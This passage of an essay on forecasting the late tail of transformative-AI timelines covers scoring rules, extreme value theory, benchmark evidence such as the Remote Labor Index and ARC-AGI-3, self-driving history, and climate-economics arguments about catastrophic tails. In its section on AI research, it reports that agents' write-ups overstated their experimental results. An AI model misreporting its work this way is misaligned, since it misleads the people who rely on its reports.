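The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but looks the best if we examine only extreme outcomes. If transformative AI arrived extremely late, people would probably look back for those who had predicted a long delay. Some of them might have had good reasons, while others would have predicted a long delay for any technology, and we couldn't tell them apart from this one case. The same bias would favor people who had predicted an extremely early arrival if AI arrived early.

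Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring every case. Some proper scoring rules do this while giving more weight to the extremes, but if no outcome has yet exceeded the chosen cut-off, the score there depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above it, and the one who put less there scores better. In one experiment, the researchers drew 100 observations at a time from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a thin-tailed forecast with one closer to the truth. As they raised the cut-off, two of the three weighted rules they tested favoured the thin-tailed forecast more often.

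In the toy model, the heavy tail gives a 3.4% chance that requirements exceed 10⁴⁵, and the normal tail gives 0.13%. Even if 3.4% were correct, the forecaster with the normal tail would score better about 97% of the time. Scoring well when tail events don't happen is therefore weak evidence for a thin tail.

### One threshold gives one outcome

A forecaster could overcome some of these problems with thousands of outcomes, but a milestone has only one requirement and so provides only one outcome. In the toy model, the normal and heavy-tailed forecasts are identical below the median, so there is a 50% chance that the outcome will fall there and provide no evidence about which tail was right. A requirement of 10³⁷ would provide almost no evidence, because the two forecasts give that value nearly the same probability density.

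Only a long run of failures would distinguish the two tails. Suppose an observer starts with equal confidence in each. Failures up to 10³⁹ would raise the probability of the heavy tail from 50% to only 52%. Failures up to 10⁴² would raise it to 75%, and failures up to 10⁴⁵ to 96%. But even if the heavy tail is right, the requirement has only a 7% chance of exceeding 10⁴², so the observer would probably never see enough failures to reach 75%. By the time failures reached 10⁴², a forecast made today would also have been wrong for a long time.

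Methods for testing the tails of forecasts use many outcomes. Allen and colleagues propose checking how often outcomes pass a high cut-off and how far beyond it they go. If 200 forecasts each gave a 5% chance of passing the cut-off, about ten outcomes should pass it. Twenty would suggest that the forecasters underestimated the chance of extreme events. The outcomes that pass should also exceed the cut-off by amounts consistent with the forecasts. The researchers tested this method on forecasts of European rainfall, for which new outcomes keep arriving.

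Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, found another method that partly avoids the 2019 result. They keep only the largest observations, divide each by a high cut-off taken from the data, and score the tail on those ratios. In a large enough sample, this can distinguish tails of different heaviness. They used it to rank models of car-injury insurance claims.

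Forecasters could apply Allen and colleagues' checks to AI by predicting the compute requirements of hundreds of smaller milestones. They would have to include the milestones AI hadn't reached, because leaving those out would remove the highest requirements. This could show whether a forecasting method usually makes its tails too thin. It wouldn't reveal the compute requirements for full automation, which might be unlike those for the smaller milestones.

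### Extreme value theory

Engineers and insurers often need to estimate the chance of something worse than they have ever seen, such as a record flood. Extreme value theory gives them a way to extrapolate from the largest events in their data. They choose a high cut-off u, keep the observations above it, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which those observations exceed it:

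P(X − u > x | X > u) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets how far the values spread, and the shape ξ determines the kind of tail. The tail ends at β/|ξ| above the cut-off if ξ is negative, is exponential if ξ is zero, and is heavy if ξ is positive. According to the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, this family approximates the tails of a very wide range of distributions if the cut-off is high enough.

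Ghosh and Resnick studied a common check on the fit, which plots the mean excess in the data against the cut-off. The mean excess is the same quantity as the expected distance left in the toy model, but here it comes from many measurements instead of one person's beliefs. For a generalised Pareto tail with ξ below 1, the plot should approach a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The check fails for the heaviest tails, where ξ is 1 or more, because the mean is infinite and the plot doesn't settle on any fixed line, even with unlimited data.

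This method suits task difficulty better than a single threshold, because researchers can sample many tasks. Suppose they find 200 tasks that need more than 10³⁰ effective FLOP, and AI can do 150 of them by the time training runs reach 10³³. All three tails below fit that result.

| Tail above 10³⁰ | Tasks left at 10³¹·⁵ | At 10³³ | At 10³⁶ | At 10⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (ξ = −0.5) | 113 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
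| Exponential (ξ = 0) | 100 | 50 | 13 | 2 |
| Heavy (ξ = 0.5) | 89 | 50 | 22 | 11 |

Before 10³³, the difference shows only in how quickly the first 150 tasks became possible. At 10³¹·⁵, neighbouring rows differ by 11 to 13 tasks, but chance alone would typically move each count by about seven. With 2,000 tasks instead of 200, the gaps would be ten times as large and chance variation only about three times as large, so the data could separate the tails.

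That would work only if the tasks were a fair sample and their difficulties were independent. A single missing ability, such as remembering months of work, might hold back hundreds of tasks, which would then be more like one independent observation than hundreds. The extrapolation also assumes that the pattern below 10³³ continues above it. The 50 unfinished tasks can't confirm that, because we know only that they need more than 10³³.

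For a single threshold, a forecaster can still choose a generalised Pareto distribution, but ξ would then be a matter of judgement.

### What can still constrain the tail

Physics limits how much compute will ever be available. Epoch AI estimates that chips of the current kind could perform at most about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year worldwide if they used 1% of the energy that the Earth gives off as heat. GATE's range for this limit runs from about 10³⁵ to 5 × 10⁴¹ FLOP a year. GATE also lets users assume that algorithms can become anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times as efficient as those of 2025. At the central estimate of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, a training run that used the whole world's supply for a year would reach between 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁶ effective FLOP.

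These limits simplify the question, though they don't make a high requirement less likely. If no run could exceed about 10⁴⁶, it wouldn't matter whether the milestone needed 10⁵⁰ or 10¹⁰⁰. A forecaster would need only the total probability above the limit, which in the toy model is 2.8% with the heavy tail and 0.04% with the normal one. That amount would count toward the probability that the milestone is never reached, at least with this kind of hardware. The shape of the tail below the limit still matters, and the limit is uncertain by several OOMs.

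The human brain is an existence proof that a physical system can do human cognitive work with a finite amount of computation. This constrains the compute needed to run AI better than the compute needed to train it. Epoch AI assumes that the hardest tasks need at least 10²⁴ FLOP a year to run, 10 to 100 times its estimate for a brain. Training is less constrained because a brain's own computation doesn't include the search that produced its design, and the computation done by evolution is a disputed upper bound on that search.

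The brain also suggests that learning algorithms could improve a great deal. Cotra's lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP is 12 OOMs below Davidson's best guess for full automation. The top of GATE's range for algorithmic improvement would close only 8 of those 12 OOMs. Someone who expects algorithms to close more of the gap has reason to give less weight to very late dates, even if they don't lower their estimate of the compute needed with today's algorithms.

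Forecasters can test a model sooner by checking precursor milestones, which the model predicts will arrive before the main one. In the earlier comparison, an even spread of tasks implies that AI should be able to do 85% of them at 5 OOMs, while the Pareto tail implies 71%. That difference would be visible one OOM before the even spread predicts full automation. For a fair test, forecasters would need to state in advance which tasks count and what result would make them change the model.

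A precursor constrains the final requirement only to the extent that the forecaster knows the gap between them. Suppose AI reaches 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² effective FLOP, as Davidson's best guess predicts. A final requirement of 10⁴⁵ then becomes implausible only if the forecaster is already confident that the gap is much smaller than 13 OOMs. Otherwise the requirement remains uncertain because the gap is uncertain, and the distribution over the gap can have a heavy tail too. Precursors also can't test for a sudden ceiling like those in GATE, because the rival curves imply the same precursors until automation stops.

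## What does current evidence say about the hardest tasks?

Testing a precursor milestone requires data on which tasks AI still fails at and how quickly that set shrinks. The broadest such measurement uses work that people had already been paid to do.

### Freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects, including animated advertisements, 3D product models, floor plans, music and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

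An AI agent gets the brief and the input files and must produce the finished work. Three people compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025, the best of six agents scored 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

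Some of the early rise came from giving agents more time, software and feedback. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their drafts.

The failures have changed too. In 2025, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. By mid-2026, the remaining faults were often harder to spot. Fable 5 designed a ring that looked good in the picture, but a closer look at the 3D model showed crude prongs around the stone. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it built was malformed.

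Many of these failures occurred on work that requires looking at a result, noticing what is wrong and fixing it in specialist software. AI systems that can't do this also can't grade the work reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had passed 6.3%. Developers often train AI on tasks that a computer can grade, so performance might improve slowly on tasks without a reliable automatic grader. The rise to 41.3% a few months later suggests that the lack of such a grader slowed progress less than expected, at least for much of the index.

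Judging by these scores, most of these projects seem closer together in difficulty than GATE assumes tasks are across the whole economy. If effective compute kept growing at the early-2025 pace of 1.1 OOMs a year, the automation rate rose by 39 percentage points over slightly more than one OOM, while GATE's default adds 15 points per OOM. The comparison is rough, partly because of the better working conditions.

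It is much less clear where the automation rate will level off. If the rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve through the October 2025 and November 2026 scores, a curve that ends at 100% gives about 17% for mid-2026, and one that levels off at 80% gives about 18%. The measured rate was 15.8%, but the choice of projects alone could easily move it by two points, more than the gap between the two estimates. By May 2027, the first curve would reach 78% and the second 68%, so another six months of results might begin to show which fits better.

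### Hard for whom?

Human working time is a poor measure of how hard this index's tasks are for AI. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took people, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Current models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. METR's time horizons assume that longer tasks are harder, which the Center accepts for coding but not for such a mixed set of work.

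The choice of tasks also has a large effect on how much work appears to remain. Brand and Burnham compared three benchmarks in February 2026:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video and other multimedia | 29 hours | 4% |

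In the same month, a forecaster could have estimated the share of digital work that AI couldn't yet do at anywhere from 26% to 96%. The graders also used different standards, which explains some of the range. Any model that starts from "the share of tasks AI can do" includes this uncertainty, even before any assumptions about the tail are added.

Partial success can also hide work that remains to be done. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average against a list of requirements. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including two newer ones, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. A report with two-thirds of the required elements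 may save its author time, but someone still has to find what is missing and supply it.

### Research on AI itself

The hardest tasks in AI research matter more for takeoff than the hardest tasks elsewhere. Machines could fail at plumbing for decades without slowing the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, but a hard research task becomes the bottleneck in that loop once AI has automated the rest of the research.

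Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company and rated how far AI automates each one. Several benchmarks cover engineering tasks like those on the list. Two evaluations in 2026 tested whether AI could carry out a whole project.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model learns from its own previous mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's performance gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the technique.

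The 15% figure is measured against an idea that worked well enough to publish. Many human projects produce nothing comparable, so the figure does not mean "15% of a human researcher". A fairer baseline would be the success rate of several research teams given the same problem and budget.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on unpublished research. The researchers took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, and additional credit to spend on experiments. For each paper, one of its original authors graded the agent's version on the conference's six-point scale. One of the agents' papers scored 2, a rejection, and the other scored 1, a strong rejection.

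The agents handled the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature. They began with hypotheses much like the original authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of the kind could work, which its human grader called "a huge leap".

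The agents' own AI reviewers never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and raised many of the problems that the human graders later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, it made many of the same mistakes, but spent its whole budget in just over two days.

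Predictions made before the experiment show how difficult it is to guess which tasks will be hard for agents. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents got past every technical problem except a bug in the software that ran them. The same group gave a median 30% chance that the papers would earn at least a weak acceptance.

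These results are limited evidence about the tail. They come from only two papers, the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading, and some members of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The models are also out of date. Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, a fifth of Fable 5.2's score. Kirgis and colleagues add that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain its 2% in Epoch AI's test.

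A larger uncertainty is whether faster AI progress needs this kind of research at all. Much of the work at AI companies may consist of improving a number that a computer can check, and agents are already good at that. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. People remained in charge, so the study does not show whether AI could have done the job alone.

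The hard part of research could also become easier quickly if AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because developers could then use the reviewers' verdicts as a reward in training. The reviewers did reject the agents' weak papers. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that they had no good AI-written papers to test the reviewers on, so the reviewers may reject everything.

### A remainder that disappeared in months

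ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore to discover the rules and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, launched it in March 2026. Its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that people could solve every game at that time, while leading models scored under 1%. These games would then have looked like part of the far tail of tasks ranked by difficulty for machines.

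ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's standard set-up and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. By November, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The games had seemed so hard partly because of the standard set-up, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard set-up with its extra reasoning switched off, and 96.7% on the adapted one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but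 got past the first level of one game only once it could remember its earlier reasoning.

The games shared a few demands, and models that met those demands could do nearly all of the games, so they weren't a long series of ever harder obstacles. On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves.

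The design of the benchmark also made a long tail unlikely. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the designers dropped or revised any game that was too hard for their human testers, and kept only games that at least two people had beaten. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. AI's success on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean decades of work remain. It's much weaker evidence about problems that have no definite goal or that few people can solve.

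### A remainder that took a decade

Self-driving cars are the usual example on the other side. Google began its project in 2009, and in October 2010 *The New York Times* reported that the cars had driven 140,000 miles with only occasional human control. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

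Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Ordinary driving had looked nearly solved ten years earlier. Developers spent much of that decade on situations that any one driver rarely meets, such as unusual roadworks or a person behaving unpredictably in the road, and on showing that the cars could handle them safely.

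Even measuring performance on rare events takes a long time. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out the scale in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least that safe, it would have to drive this far without a death:

miles = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

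By 2026, the remaining hard cases no longer prevented large-scale use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes autonomous vehicles as having reached "mass-scale deployment" with promising early safety records, and treats them as an exception among robots, which still struggle in unstructured environments. Brin had predicted five years, but a service in one area took eight and wide use took well over a decade. Companies also avoided part of the tail by choosing where their cars would drive. A car that can go anywhere in any weather is a harder milestone than a taxi service in selected cities, and people who forecast "self-driving cars" didn't always say which one they meant.

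Rare failures are especially serious in driving because a single one can kill somebody, and a driverless car has nobody on board to take over. A system that handles 99.9% of miles would still fail on about one in a hundred ten-mile trips. Failures matter less in freelance design, where a client can reject a bad drawing and lose only some time, so AI that succeeds on 41% of projects is already useful.

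The two histories also suggest checking whether the remaining failures share a cause. One improvement may remove most of them together if they do, as in ARC-AGI-3, but progress is more likely to be gradual if each has its own cause, as with many odd situations on the road. The two research agents failed in very similar ways, by abandoning ideas too early and not starting again, and many failures on the Remote Labor Index involve checking visual work, so a sudden improvement is plausible in both. There could still be a second, more varied set of difficulties that nobody will see clearly until AI gets past the shared ones.

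### Forecasters have mostly been too slow

If people regularly mistake the next stretch for a long tail, their forecasts should turn out too slow. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compares 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

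Some forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

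This is strong evidence that forecasters misjudged the speed of recent progress, and anyone who predicts late dates because they expect slow near-term progress should revise those dates. But Todd could only score forecasts that came due within 18 months, which is too soon to tell a thin tail from a heavy one. A forecaster could have predicted FrontierMath results perfectly and still be badly wrong about whether the last 5% of economic tasks will take three years or thirty.

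The misses also aren't independent. Faster growth in AI capability would raise both mathematics scores and revenue, so ten forecasts that were all too low may reflect one mistake about the pace of progress. Todd's results justify moving the middle of a forecast earlier, but they give much less reason to lower the probability that some remaining tasks will be very hard, especially tasks that forecasters were never asked about.

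### Work that no benchmark contains

Even a score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean that AI could automate all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues needed projects that one person could finish alone and that evaluators could judge immediately on a screen, so they left out tutoring, managing a team, testing a client's live website, and improving a site's search ranking, which takes time to assess. They also excluded most legal work because it involves private information. Their final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

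Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so the automation rate understates what AI can do in the easier part of remote work. Leaving out teamwork and client contact probably makes the tail of hard tasks look shorter than it is. Nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out.

The projects that remain are also tidier than most jobs. Brand and Burnham note that the agent gets a complete brief and only the files it needs, works without asking questions, and doesn't have to know a company's policies or plans. In an ordinary office, finding out what the client wants can be much of the work. They expect that if AI mastered these benchmarks, people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers now do. The share of tasks left to people could therefore stay well above zero even after every score reached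 100%.

Current evidence covers almost no physical work. The index excludes it by design, and language-model benchmarks can't measure it. Robots struggle in unstructured environments, so the tail for the whole economy may be far longer than the tail measured on computer tasks. This matters for forecasts of wages and output, though not for forecasts of full automation that cover only cognitive work.

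Law and trust create barriers that benchmarks don't measure. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Such barriers don't necessarily shrink as compute grows, so estimates of how many tasks each order of magnitude of compute automates can't be used to predict when they will fall. They matter most for work where a mistake harms an outsider or where the law requires a licensed person. AI research inside a company faces few such rules, and its managers can decide how much to trust an agent's results. Legal barriers could therefore keep people in many jobs for decades while doing little to slow a takeoff.

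## How should decision-makers treat conclusions that rest on the tail?

Governments, companies and people planning careers have to act before anyone can measure the tail, so they need to know whether a different tail would change their choice. Often it wouldn't, because a forecast's 99th percentile can move by decades without affecting a plan that depends on the next ten years.

### A choice between three plans

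Suppose a foundation wants to help the arrival of transformative AI go well. It could prepare for early arrival, for example by writing emergency plans for today's AI companies. It could fund work that takes ten years to produce results, such as building a new research field. Or it could split its budget between the two. We assume that half the budget achieves 70% of what the whole budget would, because the foundation funds the best projects first. The table gives invented values for each plan.

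| Plan | AI arrives within 10 years | In 10 to 40 years | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early preparation | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten-year work | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Split | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The foundation consults two forecasts. Both give a 40% chance that AI arrives within 10 years, with a median of 13 years and an upper quartile of 25 years. The thin-tailed forecast gives a 2% chance that AI takes more than 40 years or never arrives, and the heavy-tailed one gives 20%.

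With either forecast, early preparation is worth 5.2 on average, ten-year work 4.8 and the split 7. The split is best when the chance of arrival within ten years is between 12.5% and 62.5%. Below that range the foundation should put everything into ten-year work, and above it everything into early preparation. The late tail doesn't affect the choice, because each plan is worth the same whether AI arrives in year 20 or year 200.

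The tail can matter if ten-year work keeps gaining value. Let L be its value when AI takes more than 40 years, and let q be the probability of that. The expected values are then

ten-year work = 8 × (0.6 − q) + L × q

split = 7 × (1 − q) + 0.7 × (2 + L) × q

and ten-year work overtakes the split when

q > 2.2 / (0.3L − 2.4)

If L is 100, the foundation should switch once q exceeds 8%, so it should split its budget if it believes the thin-tailed forecast and put everything into ten-year work if it believes the heavy-tailed one. If L is 20, q would have to exceed 61%, which is impossible when 40% of the probability falls in the first ten years. The two forecasts lead to different choices only when L is between about 45 and 375, so the tail affects the choice only if ten-year work becomes more than five times as valuable in the late cases. If ten-year work becomes worthless in those cases instead,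 splitting the budget is still best under both forecasts.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists have studied a case in which the tail seems to decide everything. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in about two centuries. An extra unit is worth more to people who are poorer, and a standard formula makes its value proportional to

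C^(−η)

where C is future consumption as a share of today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, the extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth.

Suppose the logarithm of consumption, C, follows a normal distribution. If we know its spread, the average value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. But we have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and allowing for that uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution. As consumption falls towards zero, the probability then shrinks only as a power of the logarithm's size, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially with that size. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so the average is infinite for any finite amount of data. The expected loss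 from a catastrophe also has no upper limit.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman put a floor under consumption and linked it to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. If they value civilisation, per person, at 100 times a person's consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's level. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. Under the dismal theorem, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as this valuation rises, so the finite answer depends on a valuation that nobody knows how to measure. According to Weitzman, the only legitimate way to avoid this problem is to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage.

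### What the critics answered

A heavy tail isn't enough to produce the result, as Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows with a simpler model. If the probability density of consumption near zero falls as C^k, the average value of an extra unit is finite whenever

η < k + 1

Nordhaus estimated k at about 2.3 to 4.5, using economic collapses in 188 countries since 1950 and a second set of historical disasters. With k at 3, the theorem holds only if η is at least 4, which is more risk aversion than economists normally find. This is weak evidence about the far tail, though, because wars and depressions may be a poor guide to a climate that no society has experienced.

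Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include policy. Suppose a city bans building within 100 metres of a fault, based on the worst earthquake expected in a century. Planners could redo the calculation for rarer and rarer earthquakes, stopping if the best distance settles down. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the tail determines the policy. But an extreme event can dominate the expected loss without affecting the best policy. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, for example, they would not affect which defence we should choose.

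Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, examines another reply. According to this reply, the first unit of consumption that people send to the future may be infinitely valuable, but their descendants are then sure to have at least that much, so the next unit has a finite value. The best policy is then to send a limited amount. Millner objects that this requires a way to send consumption with certainty, which cutting emissions doesn't provide. In Millner's extended model, the problem returns at ordinary levels of risk aversion, above 1.5 under one common assumption about climate damage.

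Millner accepts the reply that a catastrophe can be extremely bad without being infinitely bad. The C^(−η) formula implies that people would spend almost everything to avoid even the tiniest chance of zero consumption, and they don't behave that way. Limiting how bad the worst outcome can be makes expected values finite again, but society still has to decide where that limit is.

The decision can be less sensitive to assumptions about the tail than the expected loss is. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of this debate, describes a model in which people should pay 10% of consumption a year to prevent all warming if the floor on consumption is 0.5% of today's level, and 99% if it is a ten-millionth. A leading climate model put the cost of an economy without carbon emissions at 7.4% of world output, so eliminating emissions is worth the cost under either assumption.

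### Does the theorem apply to late dates?

Damage from a changing climate can keep growing, but the cost of a late date usually has a limit. The most that people can lose by never getting transformative AI is whatever it would have brought them. If that is worth V on arrival and we discount the future at a rate r, arrival in t years is worth

V × e^(−rt)

today. This is never below zero or above V, so its average is finite for every distribution of dates, even one whose mean is infinite.

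We can also put an upper limit on how much the tail matters. If two forecasts agree up to year t and both leave a probability q beyond it, their expected values can differ by at most q × V × e^(−rt). With a 10% chance that arrival comes after year 40 or never, and a discount rate of 3%, the maximum difference is 3% of V. Without discounting it is 10%, and any difference comes entirely from how much of the tail each forecast assigns to "never".

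When a cost recurs every year until AI arrives, as with a monitoring programme, its expected total is proportional to the mean waiting time, which may be infinite. Discounting at 3% a year caps that total at about 33 years' spending, and the cap is lower still if the government can close the programme.

Weitzman's arithmetic does apply, with the opposite sign, to benefits that grow exponentially until AI arrives. If a movement's influence grew by 20% a year and the arrival date had a heavy tail, its expected influence when AI arrives would be infinite. In the foundation example, L would have no upper limit, and ten-year work would always be the better choice. No real movement can grow like that for long, because one that started with 10,000 members would outnumber today's world population within 75 years. Anyone who uses compounding to justify long-term work needs to say roughly when the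 growth stops, because that assumption can affect the conclusion more than the tail does.

The original theorem is more relevant to harm caused by AI. Nordhaus listed "robotic enslavement" beside asteroids as a possible extreme event. The risk of such harm depends on the distribution of damage and on the chance that AI arrives before people have prepared. Moving some of the probability of AI's arrival from 2080 to 2180 doesn't change either of these.

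### Choosing without a single probability

A foundation may not want to commit to either forecast. If L is 100, it could use the whole range from 2% to 20% for the chance that AI takes more than 40 years. The table gives each plan's expected value at both ends of the range and its largest regret, meaning the most it could fall short of the best plan.

| Plan | Value at 2% | Value at 20% | Largest regret |
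|---|---|---|---|
| Early preparation | 5.2 | 5.2 | 18.0 |
| Ten-year work | 6.6 | 23.2 | 1.6 |
| Split | 8.3 | 19.9 | 3.3 |

The foundation can reject the plan that only prepares early, because it is worse than both other plans throughout the range. To choose between the other two, it needs a further rule. It should choose the split if it wants the best worst case, but ten-year work if it wants to minimise its largest regret. Averaging the two forecasts also favours ten-year work, because the average is an 11% chance and ten-year work becomes better than the split above 8%.

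These rules can lead to different decisions, and choosing between them requires a judgement about how much caution is worth. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord calls it a mistake to minimise regret instead of maximising impact.

Robust choice compares plans across models that differ in structure. For example, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* shows six curves that arguably fit the same data on task length. Their predictions for a superhuman coder range from less than a year away to about ten years away, or never. A robust plan does tolerably well under all six. This method doesn't require giving each curve a probability, but someone still has to decide which models to include. Adding one in which AI takes a thousand years could change which plan looks robust.

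Hedging means preparing more for a possibility than its probability alone would justify, because being unprepared would be so harmful. In the example, the split is a hedge against early arrival. If L is 100 and the heavy-tailed forecast is right, the split falls 3.3 short of a possible 23.2, or about 14%.

Decision-makers can also tie actions to measured capability instead of dates. An AI rule might require outside testing once models can complete tasks of a certain length. The rule would apply whether that took five years or fifty, so the decision would not depend on the late tail. Conte and Kelly describe a similar approach in climate policy, using a model in which a planner cuts emissions more at first because of uncertainty, then learns from observed temperatures and corrects course within a few decades.

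Decision-makers still have to estimate the time between the trigger and the danger. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build and must be ready when AI can do tasks that take people a working year. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about a hundredfold in two years, so the trigger has to be set at about 20 hours. Public models reached up to 27 hours in METR's November 2026 tests, so work on the safeguard should already have begun. If the doubling time fell to two months, a 20-hour trigger would leave only about 13 months. Capability triggers therefore work well when the risk is a long late tail, but they give poor protection if progress is unexpectedly fast.

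If decision-makers set a trigger for action too late, they are in effect waiting for proof. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against delaying preparation until risks are immediate.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord argues that planners should use a wide distribution of timelines rather than adopt short or long ones. His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. It is for the arrival of AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours.

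Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. First, well-informed people from different fields still disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of them are wrong. Second, many of these people have wide distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave a 28% chance to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later ones. Planning only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore the other 65%.

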